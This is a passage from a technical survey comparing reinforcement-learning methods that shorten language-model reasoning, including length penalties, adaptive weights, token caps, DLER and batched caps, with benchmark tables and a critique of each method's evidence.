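On tasks with all-or-nothing scores, this rule also ranks every correct response in a group above every wrong one. If any of eight responses is wrong, the solve rate is at most 7/8, so a correct response scores at least 1/8 and a wrong one at most 0. With the fixed penalty, a correct response close to 16,000 tokens roughly ties with a short wrong one. When all eight responses are correct, the two penalties are identical.

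The table compares the versions, all trained with the same setup and tested with up to 32,000 tokens. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects.

| Benchmark | Before training | Fixed penalty | Penalty scaled by solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 71.7%, 11,100 tokens | 78.3%, 11,300 tokens |
| GPQA | 68.8%, 10,500 tokens | 68.9%, 4,500 tokens | 69.8%, 5,800 tokens |
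| MMLU-Pro | 76.4%, 3,500 tokens | 75.6%, 1,500 tokens | 77.3%, 1,900 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.4%, 14,900 tokens | 67.7%, 7,000 tokens | 70.8%, 7,400 tokens |

Training with the scaled penalty gave higher accuracy on all four benchmarks. It required few extra tokens on AIME and LiveCodeBench, but about 28% more on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The GPQA gain of 0.9 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.4 points between repeated evaluations.

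Five of the 30 AIME problems, those the fixed-penalty model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, contributed 5.4 points of the 6.6-point gain. Accuracy rose from 10% to 22% on the six hardest problems and fell from 96% to 94% on the 19 easiest.

This pattern fits the results of *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), which examined Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH-500. Accuracy depended on length mainly for questions that a model solved some of the time, where it peaked near the usual length of a correct response. Length made little difference on questions that were very easy or very hard for the model. If this holds more widely, a penalty that is weakest at the lowest solve rates permits the most extra tokens on questions where they do little to improve accuracy.

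### Waiting until accuracy is stable

A penalty can also depend on how training is going. When Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, applied Kimi k1.5's length reward from the first step, responses collapsed to very short ones and accuracy became unstable. They replaced it with what they call a lazy penalty, which works under three conditions:

- Only correct responses receive a length reward.
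- Correct responses close to the shortest correct one all receive 0.5. In the logic experiment, "close" meant within 200 tokens. Beyond that margin the reward falls with length, reaching −0.5 for the longest.
- The length reward applies only if the batch's accuracy is within a set margin of the best batch so far, five points in the logic experiment.

Correct responses of 1,000, 1,150, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens would therefore receive 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on top of their reward for correctness.

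The accuracy condition requires no minimum level of skill, and the first batch always meets it. A batch that scores well by chance also permanently raises the accuracy that later batches must reach. If the standard error of batch accuracy is two points, the best of 100 batches will typically be about five points above the true level. A model whose accuracy has not changed would then meet the condition only about half the time. This error is fairly harmless because it only suspends the shortening.

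Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles with two to eight people and also applied the penalty to the DeepScaleR training recipe for mathematics.

| Training | Logic accuracy | Logic tokens during training | Logic tokens at the end | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics tokens during training | Mathematics tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length reward | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 | 47.2% | 2,523 | 3,072 |
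| Kimi reward in a later stage | 82% | 1,477 | 763 | 46.8% | 2,523 | 1,678 |
| Arora and Zanette's reward | 68% | 772 | 843 | 35.5% | 1,517 | 1,537 |
| ThinkPrune | 76% | 832 | 793 | 45.8% | 1,589 | 1,621 |
| Lazy penalty | 93% | 889 | 535 | 48.0% | 1,692 | 1,700 |

The 14-point gain on logic comes from a comparison with Kimi's always-on reward that changes all three conditions at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. In mathematics, adding Kimi's reward in a later stage produced almost the same final model. The lazy penalty scored 1.2 points higher, but this lead comes entirely from AIME, where the difference is two questions out of 30. The clearer benefit is that training takes less compute, because the lazy penalty shortens responses during the main run. It reduced average length during training by 33% in this recipe, and by 11% and 21% in two others.

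*When to Continue Thinking* (2025) uses an absolute threshold instead. Its length penalty is zero until accuracy on a group of training data reaches a set level, then grows as accuracy rises further.

### A weight tied to accuracy

In *Thinking Fast and Right*, Su and Cardie adjust the penalty weight after every step:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (batch accuracy − reference accuracy))

The reference is roughly the accuracy of the model before shortening. In the main experiment, the starting λ and the step size η were both 0.001. A batch with accuracy ten points below the reference lowers λ by 0.0001, so ten such batches reduce it from its starting value to zero.

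The starting weight is so high that a thousand tokens cancel the whole reward for a correct answer. Responses initially averaged about 5,000 tokens, so length counts for far more than correctness during the early updates. A correct response of 5,000 tokens scores −4, which is lower than the −2 for a wrong response of 2,000 tokens.

Even so, the method worked on DeepScaleR. Average length in training fell to between 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, and accuracy on the test sets dropped by less than four points. The weight reached zero at around step 100 and stayed near zero after that. With a fixed weight, both accuracy and length fell sharply from about the same step.

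Su and Cardie compared the adaptive model with checkpoints taken every 20 steps from the fixed-weight run, and the adaptive model balanced accuracy and length better on nearly all the datasets. This is fairer than comparing only the final models, because a trainer could stop the fixed-weight run early. But the comparison includes only one fixed-weight run, and its weight was strong enough to ruin the model in little more than 100 steps, so it does not represent fixed penalties well.

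The adaptive weight could also fail. With the reference set at 0.70 instead of 0.62, λ fell to zero within ten steps and responses stayed relatively long. With a reference of 0.50, λ climbed until about step 120, when it was too large to come down before the model collapsed into very short, poor answers. A step size of 0.0001 caused a similar collapse. A step size of 0.01 made λ fluctuate, but it was safer because λ could drop to zero almost immediately.

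These results make the choice of reference important, but Su and Cardie estimated the reference from a single batch of 64 questions with four responses each. Such an estimate has a standard error of three to six points, depending on how often the four responses to a question agree. An error twice that size could stop the responses from getting shorter or badly damage the model.

### Targets for easy, medium and hard questions

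A method can change the length at which responses lose reward instead of changing the penalty's weight. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct response a bonus of 0.5 if it stays within a target length. Its LASER method keeps one target throughout training, while LASER-D has separate targets for easy, medium and hard questions and updates them automatically.

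With eight responses to a question, six or more correct ones make it easy, three to five make it medium, and fewer make it hard. At regular intervals, for example every 20 steps, the model answers about 500 monitoring questions. The new target for each group is the shortest length that satisfies

share of responses within the target × minimum number correct ≥ 1

where the minimum number correct is 6 for easy questions, 3 for medium ones and 1 for hard ones. The easy target therefore has to cover only a sixth of the responses, and the medium target a third. The hard target must cover all of them, so a single very long response can push it to the context limit. In effect, hard questions have little or no length pressure. On easy questions the target keeps falling as responses shorten, until it reaches a minimum that the trainer sets.

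The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which scored 56.9% with 10,177 tokens before training.

| Method | Trainer's setting | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASER | target of 2,048 | 57.1% | 2,895 |
| LASER | target of 4,096 | 58.7% | 3,636 |
| LASER | target of 8,192 | 60.2% | 4,509 |
| LASER-D | minimum target of 1,024 | 57.5% | 2,862 |
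| LASER-D | minimum target of 2,048 | 58.2% | 3,059 |
| LASER-D | minimum target of 4,096 | 60.3% | 3,520 |

This comparison is a stronger test than one against a single constant because it includes several fixed targets. Adapting the target made almost no difference at the shortest lengths, but at around 3,500 tokens it raised accuracy by 1.6 points, half of which came from AIME. LASER-D matched the accuracy of the longest fixed target with 22% fewer tokens. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 75.4% with 3,315 tokens, while LASER scored 73.6% with 4,158. These runs do not separate the effect of grouping questions by difficulty from the effect of updating the targets.

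On a 32-billion-parameter model, Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested only LASER-DE, a variant that is also more lenient towards long wrong answers. Token use fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.1 points.

### A budget that falls on a timetable

*Train Long, Think Short* (Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler schedule. The prompt states a token budget, which starts at 256 and shrinks by 30% every 150 steps, to 179, 125 and then 88. The length reward is highest when the response uses exactly the current budget and falls to zero at twice the budget. The model is meant to find ways to solve problems while the budget is large, then learn to state them briefly as it shrinks.

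They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K and compared this schedule with a constant budget of 87 tokens. The falling budget gave 86.2% accuracy with 89 tokens, and the constant one gave 82.7% with 87. The original model scored 83.6% with 258 tokens. The falling budget also led by 7.3 points on SVAMP, another set of school arithmetic problems, and by 4.8 points on GSM+, a set of altered GSM8K problems. This is good evidence that how training reaches a budget affects accuracy, at least for short arithmetic. In a similar comparison on MATH-500, the falling budget also scored higher, by 43.4% to 38.8%, but those models had trained on the same 500 problems used to test them.

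The shape of the schedule also mattered. All these models trained on GSM8K with budgets that fell from 256 to 87 tokens. The figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| Schedule | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One drop, halfway through training | 52.4% | 248 |
| Three drops of 30% | 57.9% | 135 |
| Seven drops of 14% | 57.9% | 115 |
| About three drops of equal size | 60.0% | 140 |

When the budget dropped only once, the model still used 178 tokens on GSM8K at the end of training, twice its final budget, so it may not have had time to adapt. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was only 9.8%.

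Hammoud and colleagues also varied the reward weights. Giving length twice the weight of correctness produced 85.4% accuracy on GSM8K with 92 tokens per answer. Reversing the weights raised accuracy to 87.3% and lengthened answers only slightly, to 94 tokens. If the two rewards have the same maximum before weighting, the length-heavy version fails the ranking test, because a wrong answer of the right length can outscore a correct one that is far too long.

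### The shortest correct answer so far

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets each question's length target from the model's own past answers. It records the length of the shortest correct response to each question so far, which can only fall during training. A correct response earns 1 if it is no more than 10% longer than this record and 0.5 otherwise, while a wrong response earns 0.

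A lucky guess could therefore set a record that no properly reasoned answer can match. All reasoned answers would then earn 0.5, so the model would have no incentive to shorten them, but any later correct guess would earn twice as much.

ExpThink also changes the advantage by dividing by the number of correct responses. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is the same for a question solved once in eight attempts as for one solved seven times. Suppose all eight responses to an easy question are correct and half of them are close to the record. GRPO's advantages would be +1 and −1, while ExpThink's are about +0.03 and −0.03. Under ExpThink, a lone correct response to a hard question gets +0.44 even if it is long. This keeps easy questions from dominating the updates, although their longer correct responses still receive a small negative advantage.

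The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 8,038 |
| Long correct answers earn 0 | 26.0% | 707 |
| Long correct answers earn 0.3 | 40.5% | 1,406 |
| Long correct answers earn 0.5 (ExpThink) | 49.8% | 2,901 |
| Long correct answers earn 0.7 | 52.2% | 4,498 |
| ExpThink with GRPO's usual advantage | 48.5% | 4,891 |

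Accuracy almost halved when long correct answers earned no more than wrong ones, which is some of the clearest evidence that the ranking test matters. HMPO fails the same test without a comparable loss of accuracy, but it compares each response with the current group's median, which is easier to reach than an all-time record.

The 0.5 is effectively a fixed weight that the trainer has to tune, and changing it substantially affected both accuracy and length. The record did not remove the trade-off between the two. Bian and colleagues describe the method as putting accuracy first, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained only 1.9 points. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model but had no length reward, gained 8.1 points on the same five benchmarks. The results for Qwen3-8B are more impressive, with average accuracy rising from 66.7% to 70.1% and responses shrinking from 8,643 tokens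 to 2,170. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a matched comparison with DAPO, the algorithm ExpThink is built on.

### How these rules respond to lost accuracy

Only some of these rules respond to lost accuracy as an accuracy floor does.

| Rule | What happens if accuracy falls |
|---|---|
| ALP | The question's penalty weight falls in proportion |
| Apriel-Reasoner | The weight on correct answers falls in proportion |
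| Lazy penalty | The length reward stops once accuracy is too far below the best batch |
| Su and Cardie's weight | The weight falls at every step while accuracy is below the reference |
| LASER-D | The question may move to a group with a longer target |
| Train Long, Think Short | Nothing; the budget keeps falling |
| ExpThink | Correct answers count for more, but the target never rises |

Su and Cardie's rule comes closest to a constraint. Apart from noise, its weight can settle above zero only if accuracy equals the reference, just as the multiplier in Li and colleagues' Leash can do so only if average length equals the target. The collapses show that training may never reach that balance. The lazy penalty resembles CRT's switch, with the model's own best batch as the reference. Its floor rises as the model improves, which avoids the problem of a reference that ordinary training would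 have overtaken. Both rules use average accuracy, so gains on easy questions can hide losses on hard ones.

The solve-rate rules work question by question but use no reference solve rate, so they treat a question that was always hard the same as one that became hard because responses got too short. If shortening responses cuts a question's solve rate from 100% to 75%, Apriel-Reasoner weakens its penalty on correct answers by a quarter but still applies it. PALU would restore the full budget because 75% is below its 80% floor.

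### Misjudging difficulty from a few responses

Solve rates estimated from eight responses are imprecise. A question that the model solves 75% of the time will get eight correct responses in 10% of groups. Correctness then has no effect on the advantages, and any length penalty has its full effect. In LASER-D, a question with a true solve rate of 50% has a 14% chance of being classed as easy and the same chance of being classed as hard.

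Under ALP, errors in the estimated solve rate do more harm on hard problems. If the true solve rate is one in eight, a group of eight responses contains no correct answer 34% of the time, and training then rewards the shortest wrong answer. The chance falls to 12% with 16 responses and 1.4% with 32, so ALP benefits from large groups. Apriel-Reasoner used groups of only eight, but its penalty begins at 14,000 tokens, so making a wrong answer even shorter than that doesn't increase its reward.

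Apriel-Reasoner's formula also has a small bias, because each correct response counts towards its own solve rate. When the true rate is one in eight, a group that contains a given correct response has an average measured rate of

(1 + 7 × 1/8) / 8 = 0.23.

Correct answers to hard questions therefore receive nearly twice the intended penalty. Calculating the solve rate for each response from only the other responses to the same question would remove this bias without extra sampling. Averaging a question's solve rate over earlier passes through the data would also reduce the noise, although the older results would come from earlier versions of the model.

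## Capping each answer at a fixed number of tokens

The most direct way to limit length is to stop generation at a fixed number of tokens. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 whether it takes 500 tokens or 3,900. A response still unfinished at 4,000 tokens earns 0, even if it was about to reach the right answer.

A model capped at 4,000 tokens per answer can't use 8,000 on a hard problem and make up for it on easy ones, as it could if 4,000 were only the required average. Below the cap, length doesn't affect the reward. A correct answer within the cap always has the highest reward in its group, so it never gets a negative advantage. If every response in a group is correct and within the cap, nothing pushes the model to write less.

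A fixed cap encourages shorter responses only because those it cuts off earn no reward. In the earlier group of four, A and B were correct at 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and C and D were wrong at 2,000 and 6,000. A cap of 2,500 tokens cuts B off before it reaches its answer. A's advantage rises to +1.73 and the other three get −0.58, so training discourages B as much as C.

Capping a model's answers only after training lowers accuracy much more than training it under a cap. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), stopping an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at 2,048 tokens cut its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, because 93% of its responses reached the limit. Versions trained to be concise used about as many tokens as the truncated model but stayed within 1.4 points of the original accuracy.

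### ThinkPrune's shrinking caps

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a cap that shrinks in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. The prompt states the current limit. After each stage, training continues from the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy on two earlier AIME competitions is no more than 10% below the original model's, in relative terms. This accuracy floor applies to the choice of checkpoint, not to the reward.

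The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with up to 32,768 tokens allowed in testing.

| Model | Before training | Cap of 2,000 from the start | Cap reduced in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens |
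| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

Compared with starting at 2,000 tokens, the staged cap raised accuracy by 1.5 points on DeepScaleR and cut token use by 23% on the DeepSeek model. It did not improve accuracy on QwQ-32B.

The trained models still exceeded the cap on hard problems. The DeepSeek model averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME 2024 after a final training stage capped at 2,000. Hou and colleagues think this shows that the cap leaves deep reasoning intact. But QwQ-32B's AIME accuracy fell from 78.8% to 72.5%, which is less reassuring.

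### DLER's case against the optimiser

Plain GRPO lost accuracy under a 4,000-token cap in the LACONIC experiments, and other capped runs have had similar trouble. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) argues that the cause is the optimiser, the algorithm that turns rewards into updates, rather than the cap. It kept a 4,000-token cap and changed three parts of GRPO. Most of its tests used DeepSeek-R1-7B, trained on DeepScaleR's problems with 16 responses per question.

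GRPO divides advantages by each group's own standard deviation, which gives extra weight to groups where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. If 15 of 16 responses are correct and the other runs out of tokens, GRPO gives that one an advantage of −3.87, almost four times the −1 that a failure gets when half the group succeeds. Before the division, the two values are −0.94 and −0.50. DLER divides both by the standard deviation over the whole batch, so the first remains only about 1.9 times the second.

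Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that tighter caps distort GRPO's advantages by increasing the variance of the rewards. Their measure of variance rose from 0.29 with a cap of 16,000 tokens to 0.40 with a cap of 4,000. However, their proof that more variance means more distortion looks wrong. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is at most 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1, so a larger standard deviation brings the normalised advantages closer to their original values.

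The change helped in practice. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling during training with GRPO, but with batch-wise normalisation it began to recover after about 100 steps and reached roughly three points above GRPO's at a similar length.

DLER next raises the upper limit of the clip in GRPO's formula from 20% to 28%. The clip removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than this limit in one update. At 20%, a token with a 1% chance can rise only to 1.2%, while one with a 90% chance can never reach the limit. Only about 1% of tokens hit the clip, but many of them were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin a new line of reasoning. If these words can't become more likely, the model's choices narrow and it stops exploring, a problem called entropy collapse. Raising the limit prevented this collapse.

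The last change, dynamic sampling, discards questions on which all 16 responses earned the same reward and draws new questions until the batch is full. Early in training, nearly half the questions had no successful response, mainly because all 16 ran out of tokens. Later, all 16 responses succeeded on nearly 40% of questions. Without dynamic sampling, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the cap. With it, they shortened quickly and then lengthened again, using more of the budget.

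GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical rewards, so it is hard to accept Liu and colleagues' claim that easy questions otherwise dominate training. The benefit more likely comes from basing each update on a full batch of informative questions. But when half the questions are uninformative, filling a batch of 512 requires generating responses to about 1,024.

### How far DLER's results go

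The table compares DLER with the starting models and with LASER-DE, on averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.7% | 10,499 | 68.0% | 7,747 |
| LASER-DE | 54.6% | 4,882 | 67.9% | 3,209 |
| DLER | 56.7% | 2,466 | 69.7% | 2,405 |

The 7B runs used the same model, data and cap with different optimisers, so they are good evidence that the optimiser caused much of the earlier loss. The accuracy comparisons cover batch-wise normalisation alone and the full recipe, so the separate effects of the other two changes are unclear.

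Liu and colleagues also trained the 7B model with other length rewards, including L1-Max's and LASER's, using the same improved optimiser. Each gave a different balance of length and accuracy, but none was clearly better than the plain cap, which took the least compute to train with because generation stops at 4,000 tokens. LASER's reward did better with the new optimiser than in the models its creators had released. If this holds more widely, many published comparisons between length rewards may reflect differences in optimisation.

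But recovering the starting model's accuracy is a modest goal. DeepScaleR, trained from the same 1.5B model with looser caps, scored 43.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.4% for the DLER model.

Repeated attempts reveal another cost. These are results for the 7B models on AIME 2024.

| Attempts per question | Original: solved at least once | DLER: solved at least once | Original: time | DLER: time |
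|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4% | 55.6% | 93 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 4 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 144 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 16 | 83.3% | 75.2% | 221 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 256 | – | 83.3% | – | 85 seconds |

The DLER model is a much better choice for someone who is short of time and can recognise a correct answer among many. Given the same number of attempts, though, it solves fewer of the problems than the original model. Equal pass@1 scores therefore don't show its loss on questions that the original model solved only occasionally.

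On a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, DLER with a 6,000-token cap reduced average length by more than half, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to training data that was too easy for the model. They took the largest quarter of the parameter changes from training, scaled them by 0.7 and added them to the original model. This raised AIME accuracy to 66.7% and kept most of the reduction in length.

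Hard truncation was much less stable in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026). Truncating responses to questions the model had already mastered led to exploding gradients and entropy collapse. Responses became longer on average, and many contained meaningless repetition. The entropy collapse fits DLER's diagnosis, but the result also shows that a cap with a simple reward can still be unstable.

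### Several problems sharing one cap

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts three problems in one prompt and sets one token cap for all three solutions together. The cap was 5,120 tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about a third of what it normally used, and 8,000 for a 4-billion-parameter model. The reward is 2 times the share of problems solved, plus 1 for the correct format. It has no length term, but a long first solution may leave too few tokens for the third.

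In a sequel, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, express this opportunity cost as a formula. If extra reasoning makes one answer more likely to be correct, the expected share of problems solved changes by

(gain in that answer's chance − total chance of the answers it crowds out) / number of problems.

Suppose a response solves three problems, and each solution takes 1,500 tokens. Another 500 tokens of checking would raise the first answer's chance of being correct from 80% to 85%. The total would be 5,000 tokens, which still fits under the cap, and the expected share of problems solved would rise by 0.05/3. Now suppose the third solution takes 2,000 tokens and is correct 60% of the time. The same checking would bring the total to 5,500 tokens, so the response would reach the cap before giving the third answer. For comparison, the table also shows a penalty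 of 0.05 per thousand tokens without a cap.

| Length of the third solution | Effect of checking under the shared cap | Effect under the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 tokens | +0.017 | −0.008 |
| 2,000 tokens | −0.183 | −0.008 |

The penalty discourages the check whether or not it would leave too few tokens for another answer. The cap discourages the check only when it would, but then very strongly. This argument assumes that the model can predict how many tokens later problems will need, which it has to learn from experience.

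After training, Yang and colleagues tested the models on one problem at a time. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 64.4% | 64.0% | 5,945 | 2,628 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 82.8% | 86.9% | 10,802 | 8,479 |

According to the abstract, accuracy consistently held or improved, but the smaller model fell from 91.4% to 87.6% on MATH-500 and from 40.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the smaller model's drop there amounts to two questions and the larger model's 13-point gain to four.

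The choice of cap adds to the uncertainty. The smaller model's average accuracy was 60.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens, 64.0% with 5,120 and 61.4% with 6,144. There is no obvious reason why raising the cap from 5,120 to 6,144 would lower accuracy by 2.6 points, so much of that difference may be noise. Yang and colleagues recommend 5,120 partly because it did best on these same benchmarks, which biases its scores slightly upward.

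### Shared caps compared with explicit penalties

Yang and colleagues also added an explicit penalty equal to the response's length divided by the maximum length. They tried weights of 2 and 5 on accuracy, and in both runs responses shrank until accuracy reached zero. They concluded that hard constraints are fundamentally better than penalties.

The penalties in this test were severe. If the maximum length was the shared cap of 5,120 tokens, a solution of average length lowered the reward by about 0.33. With a weight of 2 on accuracy, a correct answer added 0.67, so the model could expect a higher reward from skipping any problem it had less than a 50% chance of solving. With a weight of 5, this threshold was 20%.

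ALP, Leash and LACONIC use milder explicit penalties without such a collapse. The comparison therefore shows that a shared cap is safer than a large fixed penalty, but gives little evidence about whether it is safer than a well-chosen penalty.

### What the sequel added

The October 2026 sequel explains how sharing a cap among several problems can let the model learn even when responses reach the cap before finishing. If one problem has the whole cap and every response is unfinished, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing. DLER discards such groups. With three problems, unfinished responses can still earn different rewards. If four responses complete 0, 1, 2 and 1 correct answers before stopping, their accuracy rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so their advantages before normalisation are −1/3, 0, +1/3 and 0.

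This works only if some responses complete more correct answers than others. The training software must also keep unfinished responses in the update, but some systems exclude them.

Yang and colleagues found that the 8,000-token shared cap reduced the tokens generated in each training step by 82% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 79% for an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with ordinary GRPO on single problems with a 32,000-token cap. They do not measure the total computation needed to reach a given accuracy, and they give no accuracy for the GRPO models. The overall saving would be small if training with the shared cap needed many more steps.

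Across nine mathematics benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 68.8% to 69.7% and its responses became 24% shorter. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.7%. This result doesn't independently confirm the first paper, because the two papers report identical accuracy and token counts for the trained model on three of the five benchmarks they share.

### When a capped model gets more room

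All these studies used small caps in training and allowed much longer responses in testing, but they mostly reported a single test limit. *Budget Internalization*, from JetBrains, tested capped models at many limits and found that the cap had become part of the models' behaviour. It trained three models with ordinary GRPO on DeepScaleR's problems, using three random seeds for each cap. The table shows the change in each model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 from before training.

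| Model | Training cap | Change when tested at the cap | Change at the largest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 | +34.8 points | −30.2 points at 64,000 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000 | +42.4 points | −24.6 points at 64,000 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1,000 | +10.9 points | −24.8 points at 16,000 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2,000 | +14.8 points | −20.6 points at 16,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1,000 | +23.3 points | −25.4 points at 16,000 |
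| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2,000 | +12.6 points | −13.1 points at 16,000 |

With 64,000 tokens available, the original Qwen model averaged 27,320, while the two capped versions averaged 4,970 and 6,220.

The gains at the cap are large partly because the original models rarely finish within it. All the original Qwen model's AIME responses were incomplete at 4,000 tokens. Forcing it to answer at that point raised its accuracy from 0.6% to 9.4%. This is still far below the capped model's accuracy, so training must have taught the model to reason in fewer tokens. On GPQA, forcing an answer raised accuracy from 4% to 60%, which suggests that the model had often reached the answer long before it stopped writing.

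Stopping too soon does not fully explain the losses. The researchers removed the capped model's final answer, added the word "Wait" and made the model continue, up to four times. It wrote about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem, but its accuracy at the 64,000-token limit did not change.

Scores fell less in other subjects. At 64,000 tokens, the Qwen model trained with the 8,000-token cap lost 2.2 points on GPQA while using 59% fewer tokens, and 1.0 point on LiveCodeBench while using 78% fewer. Many users would consider this a good trade-off.

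### What causes the loss

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of 8,000 tokens, varying one part of the training at a time. These are the model's accuracies on the same AIME problems at three test limits.

| Training | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| GRPO without division by response length | 48.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
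| Extra penalty near the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Unfinished responses ignored | 38.3% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Unfinished responses forced to answer | 7.0% | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| Strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 32.4% | 69.4% | 70.1% |
| Easier training questions, from GSM8K | 20.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |

No version kept both the gain at 8,000 tokens and the original accuracy at 64,000. The strong drift penalty may be the best compromise for a model that will run under several limits. It more than tripled accuracy at 8,000 tokens and does not appear to have reduced it at 32,000, although the margin of error for each figure is around ten points.

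Supervised training on truncated solutions caused the same damage. The model scored 83.0% at the 64,000-token limit after training on its own correct solutions that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, but only 40.4% after training on longer solutions that the researchers had cut at 4,096 tokens and forced to a correct answer. The loss therefore doesn't depend on GRPO. Nobody has tried DLER's full recipe on this model, but the supervised result makes it unlikely that a better optimiser would remove the problem entirely.

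DLER's 7B model probably kept its accuracy on AIME because it gained less from long reasoning than Qwen3.5-4B did, so it had less to lose under a cap. Before training, it scored 55.4% with an average of 13,241 tokens, while Qwen3.5-4B scored 78.8% with about twice as many.

The effect of a cap also depends on how often responses hit it. Before training, 79% of the Qwen model's responses to DeepScaleR's problems exceeded 8,000 tokens, compared with 24% on GSM8K, where the later loss was much smaller. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for controlling robots, compared caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens alongside a reward for brevity. The smallest cap substantially harmed complex reasoning, and the largest gave the best performance with only moderately longer responses. Measuring the share of unfinished responses before training is an easy way to spot a cap that is too tight.

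### Telling the model about its cap

If prompts signal which requests are capped, a model might still reason at length on the others. To test this, *Budget Internalization* trained two more copies of Qwen3.5-4B, one with a cap of 4,000 tokens and the other with a cap of 16,000. Their training prompts included the sentence "You have a N-token reasoning budget", with the actual cap in place of N. The paper then tested each copy on AIME with and without the sentence, allowing 64,000 tokens in both cases.

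| Model | Sentence in the prompt | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 76.1% | 27,300 |
| Original | 4,000-token budget | 76.1% | 23,400 |
| Original | 16,000-token budget | 77.2% | 23,400 |
| Trained with a 4,000-token cap | none | 52.2% | 5,600 |
| Trained with a 4,000-token cap | 4,000-token budget | 38.3% | 2,500 |
| Trained with a 16,000-token cap | none | 65.0% | 10,600 |
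| Trained with a 16,000-token cap | 16,000-token budget | 59.4% | 9,300 |

The sentence had little effect on the original model. The model trained with a 4,000-token cap responded to it too strongly, using only 2,500 tokens and losing almost 14 points. Leaving the sentence out did not restore that model's earlier reasoning, since it still scored 24 points below the original model. The larger cap did less harm both with and without the sentence.

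This is a weak test of budget-conditioned training in general. Each copy was trained with only one number, so its training, unlike L1's, did not require it to learn what the number meant. A model trained on a mix of small and very large caps might still reason at length when the prompt allows it. The researchers suggest training with several caps as future work.

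## Measuring whether accuracy survived the shortening

A shortened model can match the original's average score and still lose accuracy on hard questions or stop benefiting from extra tokens. Published comparisons often miss this because they test each method at only one setting, and the methods' outputs differ in length. For example, Leash tested its fixed-weight control with only one weight, and CRT's accuracy losses became clear only on a second model.

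### A procedure for fair comparison

A trainer who wants to know whether one method is better than another can take four steps:

1. Train each method at several settings of its weight, budget or floor, which gives a curve of accuracy against length.
2. Compare the curves at the same average length.
3. Train one more model on the same questions, for the same number of steps and with the same maximum response length, but with no length control.
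4. Repeat the most important runs with different random seeds.

Suppose method X scores 60% at 3,000 tokens, while method Y scores 57% at 2,500 and 61% at 4,000. A straight line between Y's two results gives 58.3% at 3,000 tokens, so X is 1.7 points better at that length, even though Y has the highest score. This comparison works only for lengths within the range that both methods reached.

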